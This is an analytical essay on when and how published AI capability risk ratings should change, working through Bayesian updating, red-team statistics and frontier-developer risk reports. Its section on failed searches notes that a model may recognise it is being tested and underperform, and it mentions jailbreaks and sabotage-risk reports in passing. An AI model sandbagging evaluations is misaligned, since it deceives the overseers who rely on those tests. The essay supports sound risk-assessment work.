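# Revising AI Capability Risk Assessments: When and How a Judgement of Threat Should Change

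## What a capability risk assessment claims and which parts of it can change

A capability risk assessment is a published judgement of how much harm an AI model's abilities could lead to, given who might use them and what safeguards exist. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models publish these assessments, as do government institutes and independent testers. They usually sum up each assessment in a rating, such as "very low", "low" or "High", and revise these ratings every few months.

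A rating combines several judgements, and a revision may change only one of them. For example, suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron and wants to know whether it would let a novice, someone with no training in computer security, break into a company's network.

### The parts of an assessment

The developer begins by measuring a capability. It recruits forty novices, gives twenty of them Heron and the other twenty a search engine, and asks them all to break into a practice network. Four succeed with Heron and one without. This is a result about ability under test conditions, and it falls well short of showing that Heron would cause harm. According to Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, most AI risk management has relied on such tests because they are fairly simple to run. They add that the tests give only a lower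 bound on what a model can do, and that the danger also depends on the skill of its users and the setting in which they use it.

The developer writes down a threat model, which describes a route from the capability to a harm, including who acts, what help the model gives and what follows. In Heron's case, a petty criminal buys an ordinary account, has the model find a way into a mid-sized company and write the attack code, and then demands a ransom. The company loses more than $10 million. The developer also lists its safeguards, the measures that reduce harm from the capability. Heron has a filter that blocks requests for attack code, a team that bans suspicious accounts, and locks on the model's files that stop a thief from running a copy with the filter removed.

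Capability and safeguards need separate tests, and an assessor may know a good deal about one and little about the other. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Its testers then took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's word about the safeguards.

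From these pieces the developer estimates the likelihood of an outcome. For Heron, it puts the chance that at least one attack of the kind described happens within a year of release at 2 percent. The figure means little without the $10 million attached. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a scheme that accepts an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm but rejects 95 percent, and accepts a 1 percent chance of serious harm but rejects 5 percent. A single number like "2 percent" is also usually more exact than the evidence allows. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from nuclear power and aerospace. It recommends using coarse bands, such as whole orders of magnitude, and writing out the assumptions behind each estimate.

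Confidence is how well supported the assessor thinks the likelihood estimate is. Two assessors might both put the likelihood for Heron at 2 percent, one after trials with four hundred novices and a year of incident records, the other after a single afternoon with forty novices. The second estimate should change much more when the next result comes in.

Published assessments do not always state the level of risk separately from the confidence in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) did so for one threat, the use of its models to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, which the company rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It called the risk from automated research and development simply "very low". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that second judgement and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (*Review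 of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). One can make that objection and still think the risk is small. For outside audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale for confidence, with four "assurance levels". These range from the auditor relying heavily on what the company provides to the auditor being able to rule out significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level.

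The remaining parts of the assessment are the rating and the action. Heron's developer calls anything under 5 percent "low", 5 to 20 percent "moderate" and anything above that "high", so Heron is "low". The developer's policy allows public release with the filter on at "low", and restricts network-security features to vetted customers at "moderate". Many developers also set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which they say they will take stated precautions. A threshold concerns what a model can do, while the rating concerns harm, so a model can cross a threshold and keep its low rating. For example, in November 2026 METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section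 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

### Who publishes assessments, and how often

Most of what the public knows about these risks comes from the developers, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted in November 2026. The most common document they publish is the system card, which accompanies a model's release and consists largely of test results. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its public models together and some that it uses only internally. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report includes an assessment of the overall level of risk and the company's reasons for carrying on, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The practice grew out of a trial in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the company's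 models from that summer and published the assessment with an internal review and one by METR.

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic also commits to publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

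Government institutes schedule their work around developers' release dates. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release, but Transformer points out that companies don't have to act on the findings. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, is slower. It first appeared in January 2025 as an annual document, but by October its leaders had decided that a year was too long to wait and issued the first of its shorter "Key Updates" (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

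METR is the outside evaluator that appears most often in these documents. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though Scripps News reports that AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. It tests individual models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reviews companies' own risk assessments (METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026)). In February and March 2026 it also ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

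These schedules are all slow compared with how quickly AI systems change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model, the software around it and the ways people use it. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions are no longer met.

### Absolute and marginal risk

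Heron's 2 percent risk includes every serious attack that a novice carries out with Heron. Suppose four rivals already sell models that are equally capable and well guarded, and in three out of four cases the novice would have used one of those instead. Releasing Heron would then add about half a percentage point to the danger that companies face. This increase over the risk that other models already pose is Heron's marginal risk, and the full 2 percent is its absolute risk.

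There is a good case for considering marginal risk in a release decision, because it measures how much risk the developer can prevent by withholding the model. But if every developer reports only marginal risk, the total risk can go unpublished. Five developers with equivalent models can each truthfully report that their model adds half a percentage point, while the chance that a novice succeeds with one model or another is, say, 6 percent. Marginal risk can also fall because a competitor has released a similar model, even if the developer's own model and safeguards have not improved.

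Anthropic moved some way from the absolute standard towards the marginal one when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Until then it had committed to bring the absolute risk from its models down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It argued for the change on the grounds that if careful developers pause and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. But Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

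Anthropic uses the word "absolute" for two different quantities, which could earn different ratings. In the February report, it refers to the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the policy, it also refers to the risk that remains from Anthropic's own models after safeguards.

### Five ways from "low" to "moderate"

Six months after release, the developer raises Heron's rating from "low" to "moderate". At least five different things could have happened.

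It may have new evidence. In a second trial, 11 of 20 novices with Heron broke into the practice network, and the developer raised its estimate from 2 percent to 8. (How far such a result should move the estimate is a matter for Bayesian updating, the rule for combining evidence with prior belief.)

Or the developer may have run no second trial. Instead, an analyst reread the records of the first and noticed that most of the novices who failed were stuck on the same step, installing a common tool, when their afternoon ran out. A criminal would have more time, so although the result is still 4 out of 20, the developer now thinks it points to 8 percent. This is re-analysis, a change of judgement that comes from thinking again about evidence already held. It is often possible because the evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at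 Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

The developer may instead have corrected an error: the scoring program had recorded seven successful break-ins as failures, so the first trial's true result was 11 out of 20. Errors can also concern safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, in the same report that downgraded its February safety verdict. Any assessment that assumed those filters were working on all traffic would have relied on a false premise.

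In a redefinition, the estimate for Heron is still 2 percent, but the developer has redrawn its scale so that "moderate" begins at 1 percent. Real policies often change this way. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that in April it clarified what "doubling the rate of progress" meant in one threshold, after readers noted that the phrase could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In May it revised another threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons.

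The last possibility is a change in caution. The developer still thinks the true figure might lie anywhere between 0.5 and 8 percent, but it now rates Heron by the top of that range instead of by its central estimate. (Anthropic gave uncertainty as its reason for choosing a more conservative misalignment rating in August 2026, according to a news item on Webull.) Caution can also change what a developer does without changing its judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but it published a report on the model's sabotage risk because the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Caution can be hard to distinguish from redefinition, because a rule to rate by the top of the range becomes part of the scale once a developer writes it into its policy and applies it to every model.

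The announcement is the same in all five cases, so a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell whether conditions in the world, the analysis or the rating criteria changed. The five cases have quite different consequences for, say, the head of security at a company that Heron's users might attack.

| Source of the change | Estimated likelihood | Where "moderate" begins | What it means for the "low" of six months ago |
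|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | 2% → 8% | 5% | Reasonable on what the developer then knew |
| Re-analysis | 2% → 8% | 5% | The developer already held evidence for a higher figure |
| Correction of an error | 2% → 8% | 5% | It rested on a false number |
| Redefinition | 2% | 5% → 1% | Still right on the old scale |
| Change in caution | 2% (range 0.5–8%) | 5% | Still right under the old rule |

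After a redefinition, she has no new reason to worry. After a correction, she should probably check the past six months of network records, because the danger was there throughout and the developer had told her otherwise. Of the five, new evidence has the least clear implications for her. If the second trial tested the same Heron with the same tools, her company had been exposed since release without anyone knowing. If the developer had given Heron better tools in the meantime, the exposure is recent.

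Several of these changes can happen at once. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with a section on thresholds the company had updated since its previous report, for automated AI research and for novel weapons, so anyone comparing it with February's report has to separate the new definitions from the new judgements. A rating can also stay the same while the judgement behind it changes. In April 2026 Anthropic again rated alignment risk as very low when it assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but judged the risk to be higher than for its earlier models.

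## How far new evidence should move a judgement

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. To use it, an assessor needs a prior, which is the probability she gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and estimates of how probable the evidence was if the claim is true and if it is false.

### A worked case

Suppose Heron's developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model gives real help to attackers. It runs a test that has a 60 percent chance of coming out positive if Heron gives such help and a 20 percent chance if it does not. Among 1,000 models with these same chances, on average 100 would help attackers, and 60 of those would test positive. Of the 900 that would not help attackers, 180 would also test positive. So 60 of the 240 models that test positive help attackers, and a positive result raises the probability for Heron to 25 percent.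 Of the 760 that test negative, 40 help attackers, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 5 percent.

The calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive result, it is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is 25 percent again. For a negative result, it is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half, so the odds become 1 to 18.

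A second positive result with the same ratio would bring the odds to even. This assumes the second test's errors are independent of the first's, but safety tests often reuse similar prompts. Kaur (2026) gives the usual correction for this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If prompts come in families of 25 similar ones, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a test with 520 prompts carries about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

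Strong evidence about what a model can do may be much weaker evidence about harm. In the second Heron trial, 11 of 20 novices broke into the practice network. Suppose that beforehand the developer gave a 90 percent probability to a true success rate of one in five, and 10 percent to a rate of one in two. The trial result is about 350 times more probable if the higher rate is true, so the developer should now be 97 percent sure of that rate. Its estimate of the chance of a serious attack should change far less, because an attack also needs a criminal who tries and a filter that fails. If the developer puts that chance at 1.3 percent under the lower rate and 8.2 percent under the higher, its estimate rises from 2 percent to 8 percent.

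### Today's estimate and tomorrow's

Before running the test in the worked case, the developer can calculate that its estimate has a 24 percent chance of rising to 25 percent and a 76 percent chance of falling to about 5 percent. The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is 10 percent, its starting estimate. For every test and every prior, today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's, a rule often called conservation of expected evidence. If an assessor expects her estimate next month to be 20 percent, averaged over everything she might learn, it should be 20 percent now.

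If a positive test result would raise the estimate of risk, a negative result must lower it, at least slightly.

The rule applies to one claim at a time. A developer may be sure that its next model will be more dangerous than Heron and still have no reason to raise its estimate for Heron. But a claim about harm from all of the developer's models over the next two years already covers the next model.

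The rule allows people to predict the direction of a revision, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99 percent sure that her confidence will rise. It will rise by one point if she is right and fall by 99 if she is wrong, so the expected change is zero. Likewise, Heron's developer has a 76 percent chance of lowering its estimate but no reason to lower it yet.

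Carlsmith wrote the essay because he had noticed that people, himself included, grew more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even though they had expected better models. In his example, from when GPT-4 was new, someone thinks it 80 percent likely that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not, so her estimate today should be 42 percent. If she goes by her feelings instead and says 10 percent, she has left out what she already believes about the future. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that the advanced systems that could cause it would arrive at 65 percent. These figures imply that once he saw such systems he would be about 92 percent sure that things would be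 fine, but on reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that. He more than doubled his estimate of the risk soon afterwards.

An assessor should also give her probability at most a 1 in *x* chance of growing *x*-fold. If she gave it a higher chance, the average of her possible future estimates would be above today's figure, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case. When Heron's developer published its 2 percent estimate, it should have thought the estimate had at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 8 percent. An assessor whose estimate is one in a million should be at least 99.9 percent sure that it will never reach one in a thousand.

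Within that limit, a person can reasonably expect to become more worried about something she thinks will probably not happen. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead saying so. The risk of death is 8 percent now, and will probably rise to 10 percent when no sign appears. Someone who thinks dangerous models are likely to arrive, and likely to prove manageable, could be in the same position. But she should expect a similarly modest rise, and a jump to 50 percent would require evidence she had not foreseen.

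Carlsmith does not want any of this to hold people to a bad number. An assessor whose old estimate was careless should drop it, even if by the old estimate's own lights the new one was absurdly improbable. (Bayes' rule has little to offer an assessor who is only rethinking facts she already knew, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence.)

### Whether to trust a future judgement

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger version of the rule, called the reflection principle. Supposing that you will later give a claim a probability of *r*, you should give it *r* now:

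P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

He supported it with a betting argument. Anyone who violates the principle will accept a series of bets, some now and some later, that loses money whatever happens.

The principle has well-known exceptions, which Briggs (2009) sorts into six types in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms, but that is no reason to believe it now. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will forget the meal. Your later self will rely on your general habits and give a probability of 10 percent to your having eaten spaghetti, but you can see it on your plate now. Other examples include a traveller who knows that he will come to distrust a perfectly accurate memory, and a student who expects a university to change her standards of evidence.

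Briggs concludes that the principle binds only people who are certain that they will learn true things and update on them correctly. Everyone else should correct for the error they expect. For example, a persuasive friend is going to tell you how a coin landed. You will believe him completely, but there is a 5 percent chance that he will be guessing and wrong. Your probability for heads now, supposing that you will end up certain of heads, should be 95 percent. Briggs also argues that the lost bets may show only that the bettor doubts her own future judgement, which is often a reasonable doubt.

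Van Fraassen's view is closer to this than the counterexamples suggest. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that his critics' cases mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the original principle as one about learning and other favourable changes.

An AI risk assessor can use Briggs's correction directly. Suppose she expects that a widely reported incident would raise her estimate to 40 percent, and thinks ten points of that would be alarm. The incident could then justify at most 30 percent, so she should use 30 in her average today. Carlsmith compares this to a fear of flying, where the passenger knows in advance that her estimate of the danger will be too high once she is on the plane. On AI, he mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He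 insists on doing so whether that later self is more worried or calmer, since it would be cheating to dismiss only the calm as bias.

The hardest of Briggs's six cases is probably the most relevant to published ratings. A scientist at a small university believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if she expects the contrary evidence to be sound, she should lower her confidence now, before it arrives. I think this is right. A developer whose past ratings of "very low" mostly had to be raised within the year is in much the same position. Its record is evidence that the current rating may also be too low, even though nobody has yet found anything wrong with that rating.

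### Checking a series of revisions

Outsiders seldom know what likelihoods an assessor used, but they can sometimes see the sequence of probabilities she gave. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only that sequence. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100 percent. If an assessor updates consistently, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

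In the worked case, a positive result moves the estimate by 0.15 and a negative one by about 0.047. Squaring these and weighting them by the probability of each result, 0.24 and 0.76, gives an expected movement of about 0.0071. Uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. It rises to 0.1875 after a positive result and falls to about 0.0499 after a negative one, which gives a weighted average of about 0.0829. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore about 0.0071, the same as the expected movement.

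The equality follows from the rule about tomorrow's estimate. If the probability moves from *p* to *q*, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The assessor knows *p* before the evidence arrives, and *q* equals *p* on average, so the expression averages to zero.

Too much movement means the assessor keeps changing her mind without becoming correspondingly more certain. She may be overreacting to each new result or neglecting the prior. In an extreme case of prior neglect, a developer ignores the 10 percent prior and starts from 50 percent before each test. A positive result then raises the estimate to 75 percent and a negative one lowers it to 33 percent, so even a reassuring test leaves the estimate at more than three times the prior. Too little movement suggests underreaction or confirmation bias, in which the assessor gives her existing view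 too much weight. A strongly biased assessor can become very confident with very little movement.

The test can't show from a short series of ratings that an assessor updated inconsistently. Anthropic rated alignment risk as very low in July 2026 and raised it to low in August, which it linked to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low in September. If, for illustration, "very low" meant 1 percent and "low" meant 5 percent, the total movement would be 0.0016. By Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, movement in a series that starts at 1 percent has to reach about 0.2 before one can reject consistent updating at the usual 5 percent level. For a series that starts at 10 percent, they put the cut-off at 1.64. An assessor who swung between 10 and 25 percent in every quarterly report would need 18 years to reach that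 cut-off.

These cut-offs are deliberately cautious, and a long run of swings can be strong evidence of inconsistency before it reaches them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that nobody should assign more than a 0.5 percent probability to their estimate going from 20 percent to 30 percent and back ten times, though two such round trips could have a probability of about a third. It is even harder to show that an estimate moves too little, because a consistent assessor can drift to near certainty in tiny steps if each uneventful day is slightly reassuring. For their main test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend pooling enough series of estimates to bring total movement to at least 3, which for AI risk would mean numerical estimates from many assessors on many questions.

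### Tests that every strong model passes

A test is saturated when capable models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, notes that the model solved about 100 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that it could no longer track progress in cyber capabilities with the current benchmarks.

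Suppose a model passes such a test with probability 0.98 if it gives real help to attackers and 0.95 if it does not. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.03 and raises a prior of 10 percent to only 10.3 percent, while a failure would lower it to about 4 percent. A saturated test can therefore matter to a rating even though a pass is almost no evidence of danger. When earlier models failed the test, the developer could cite the failures as evidence of safety. The developer lacks that evidence for a model that passes, so the estimate returns to roughly what it would have been without the test.

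An impressive score supports one hypothesis over another only if it was more probable under that hypothesis. It is easy to mistake for strong evidence because it may be a result that nobody expected. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), a statistics paper, gives an example in which an observation has a probability of one in a thousand under each of two hypotheses, so seeing it would be very surprising but would not favour either one.

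Readers can't do this calculation if a developer doesn't say what it expected. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for this in its biology tests of the o3 model. OpenAI wrote that one test was nearing saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat a baseline set by human experts. The company said its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did not explain how the scores led to that judgement, or which scores would have changed it.

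When tests saturate, assessors rely on other evidence. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". Impressions from people who use a model every day could well distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones better than a saturated benchmark does. But it is hard to say how probable those impressions would have been if the model were more dangerous, and therefore how far they should move an estimate.

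### Searches that find nothing

Failing to find a dangerous capability is evidence against it only to the extent that the search would have found it if it existed. Kaur works this out for red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Suppose either one prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful answer or one in 2,000 does. If 520 prompts produce none, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate over the lower is 0.77. A prior of 10 percent on the higher rate would fall only to 7.9 percent, because a test of that size would probably have found nothing under either rate.

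With rates of one in 100 and one in 200, the same clean result has a ratio of 0.07, which lowers a probability of 10 percent to 0.8 percent. The table shows how many independent prompts, all with harmless answers, are needed to shift the odds by various factors. Each row compares a rate with one half as high.

| Harm rate in question | Odds fall 2-fold | Odds fall 10-fold | Odds fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
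| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A suite of that size can provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, which may be the catastrophic ones.

One harmful answer in a test can be evidence for a higher or a lower rate of harmful answers, depending on which rates are being compared. A single harmful answer in 520 is 1.54 times as likely if the rate is one in 1,000 as if it is one in 2,000, so it supports the higher rate. The same result supports a rate of one in 200 over one in 100, because at one in 100 the testers should have seen about five harmful answers.

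Skilled testers can get much more out of a failed search. In another of Kaur's examples, a team of attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails once, the odds of danger fall ninefold, and a prior of 10 percent drops to about 1.2. If it would succeed against both kinds of model 90 percent of the time, its failure says nothing about which kind it faced. A high success rate therefore does not make a search informative. (Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, since an attacker chooses each prompt in the light of the last.)

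To know how often a search would find a dangerous capability, testers need to run it on what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have that capability. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish the search's success rate. Even a good control can mislead if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and underperforms, because the search is then less likely to succeed than it was on the control.

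Without that information, a reader has to judge the search by how thorough it looks. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), thought OpenAI's published tests of the model so thin that he was not confident they would have picked up new dangerous capabilities. He still judged new large risks unlikely, partly from how people were reacting to the model. The clean results contributed little to that judgement, which is correct by Kaur's arithmetic. If the tests had a known success rate, clean results would justify lowering the estimated risk by a definite amount, although no search can prove that a capability is absent.

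### Time passing without the event

Months in which nothing happens are also evidence, though no one publishes them as a result. Suppose that if Heron gives real help to attackers, there is a 30 percent chance in any six months of a publicly known attack in which it played a part, and that if it does not, the chance is 5 percent. Six months without such an attack then have a likelihood ratio of 0.70 divided by 0.95, or 0.74, and the developer's estimate should fall from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. After two years without one, the estimate should be about 3 percent, provided that each half-year is independent of the others.

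Six quiet months are weaker evidence of safety if attacks can go unnoticed. If only one attack in ten came to light, the two chances of seeing one would be 3 percent and half a percent, and six quiet months would lower the estimate only from 10 percent to 9.8. A quiet period is also weak evidence against a danger that gives no early signs. Carlsmith compares such a danger to a car crash, whose probability stays low until a moment before the impact. Anyone who thinks AI risk is like that should take little comfort from a quiet year, but also can't treat early incidents as strong confirmation. Carlsmith recalls hearing someone say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That is inconsistent, because if an incident would have raised the estimate, its absence should lower it.

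A published rating can have the same fault even if no one states it as a principle. If a developer raises its rating after every incident and leaves it unchanged after every quiet period, the rating can only go up. Tomorrow's figure will then be higher than today's on average, which means today's is too low. The developer could fix this by lowering the rating a little after each quiet quarter, or by starting higher. Leaving the rating unchanged after a quiet period is also a judgement about the evidence, and it is correct only if the quiet was equally likely whether the threat was high or low.

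A forecast with a deadline also falls as the time left runs out. Heron's original estimate was the chance of at least one serious attack within a year of release. After nine months without a serious attack, only three months remain in which one could occur, so the estimate should be lower even if the developer has learned nothing about the model. It would be a mistake to report this drop as evidence that the model is less capable than first thought, because it comes only from the passage of time.

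### How people depart from the rule

Experiments find both overreaction and underreaction to new evidence, and which one occurs seems to depend largely on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used a tightly controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found in each that people revised their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. According to the paper, earlier research had concentrated on highly informative signals, while people in many real settings face a steady stream of weak ones.

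*Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how narratives shape beliefs, found that participants overreacted to informative signals in every condition. It estimated the strength of their reactions on a scale where 1 is the correct response. For participants whose answers best fitted a simple Bayesian model, the estimate was about 2.1 when the problem involved an urn and 3.3 when it came with a story. For a second group, whose answers fitted a different model, the estimate was about 2.1 in both conditions, so the effect of the story is less certain than the overreaction.

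*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that people who underweight their priors may overreact to news and yet hold views that are too moderate on average. They may even become less sure of a hypothesis after seeing evidence that supports it, because they discount some of what they already knew each time they update.

Practised forecasters also make these errors, though smaller ones. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Random reporting errors would have had to be implausibly large to explain the excess. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, came close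 to passing the test once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

None of these studies looked at professional AI risk assessors. If the pattern carries over, assessors will tend to overreact to each new benchmark score or reported jailbreak, most of which are weak evidence, and underreact to the occasional result that should change the rating by itself.

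## Changing a judgement without new evidence

The analyst who reread the records of Heron's first trial noticed that most of the failed novices ran out of time at the same step. She raised the estimate from 2 percent to 8 percent, although she had received no new evidence. A sceptic could argue that this was irrational because her belief should depend on her evidence, which had not changed since the previous month.

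### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of a reasoner who has already worked out everything her evidence implies. Philosophers call such a reasoner logically omniscient. Standard probability theory assumes that everyone is like this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Someone who obeyed the theory perfectly would never be unsure of the answer to a long multiplication. But what real people believe depends both on their evidence and on how far they have thought it through.

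The second premise is ambiguous. "The evidence" could mean the file of trial records, which is the same as last month, or everything the analyst knows, which now includes the fact that the failures cluster at one step. If the sceptic means everything she knows, his second premise is false. If he means only the records, his first premise is false, because the clustering clearly matters to how anyone should read the trial.

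Even if both premises were true, they would not justify keeping the old rating. If one body of evidence supports only one estimate, then 2 percent and 8 percent can't both be right, but that is no reason to prefer the earlier one. An assessor who keeps the old number after finding a mistake in the reasoning behind it is still relying on that mistake.

The argument does rule out one kind of change. Suppose an assessor's estimate rises from 2 percent on Monday to 8 percent on Friday, although she has observed nothing new and worked nothing out in between. Then her mood has changed or someone has pressured her, and neither is a reason to think Heron is more dangerous.

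### The problem of old evidence

Philosophers of science have argued about a similar case for decades. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory, general relativity, gives this figure. Physicists have treated the result as strong support for the theory ever since, even though the excess had been known for more than fifty years.

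In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayes' rule gives such a fact no weight. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If everyone is already certain of *E*, then P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, so P(H | E) equals P(H). Mercury's orbit was already known, so by this reasoning it could not have supported relativity at all. Glymour gave this as a reason for not being a Bayesian.

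Some Bayesians reply that the problem was never real. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that Glymour considered only one hypothesis, when Bayesian analysis normally compares two or more. It also argues that he misread the conditional probabilities, which concern how probable Mercury's motion would be if a theory were true, regardless of what astronomers already know. An excess of 43 arcseconds is expected under relativity and very surprising under Newton's theory, so the likelihood ratio is large however old the observation is. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that Glymour confused the certainty *E* has once people accept it with the probability it had beforehand, as part of the prior.

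These replies explain why Mercury's orbit supports relativity, but not why a physicist's confidence should have risen in November 1915, when neither the orbit nor the theory's relation to it had changed since October. The 2008 paper treats this as a separate problem, the new explanation of old evidence, and it is the one Heron's analyst faces.

Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that physicists had learned a logical connection, namely that the theory implies the observed orbit. They could be uncertain of that connection beforehand and update when they learned it, as with any other fact. To allow for this, Garber had to relax the assumption of logical omniscience. As *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) explains, his reasoner remains certain of simple tautologies such as "it is raining or it is not", but may be unsure whether one statement follows from another in less obvious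 ways.

Suppose a physicist in October 1915 gives relativity a 20 percent chance of being true. She thinks the calculation has a 60 percent chance of coming out at 43 arcseconds if the theory is true (dust near the Sun might account for part of the excess) and a 5 percent chance if it is false. Einstein's result then has a likelihood ratio of 12. Her odds go from 1:4 to 3:1, and her probability rises to 75 percent without any new observation.

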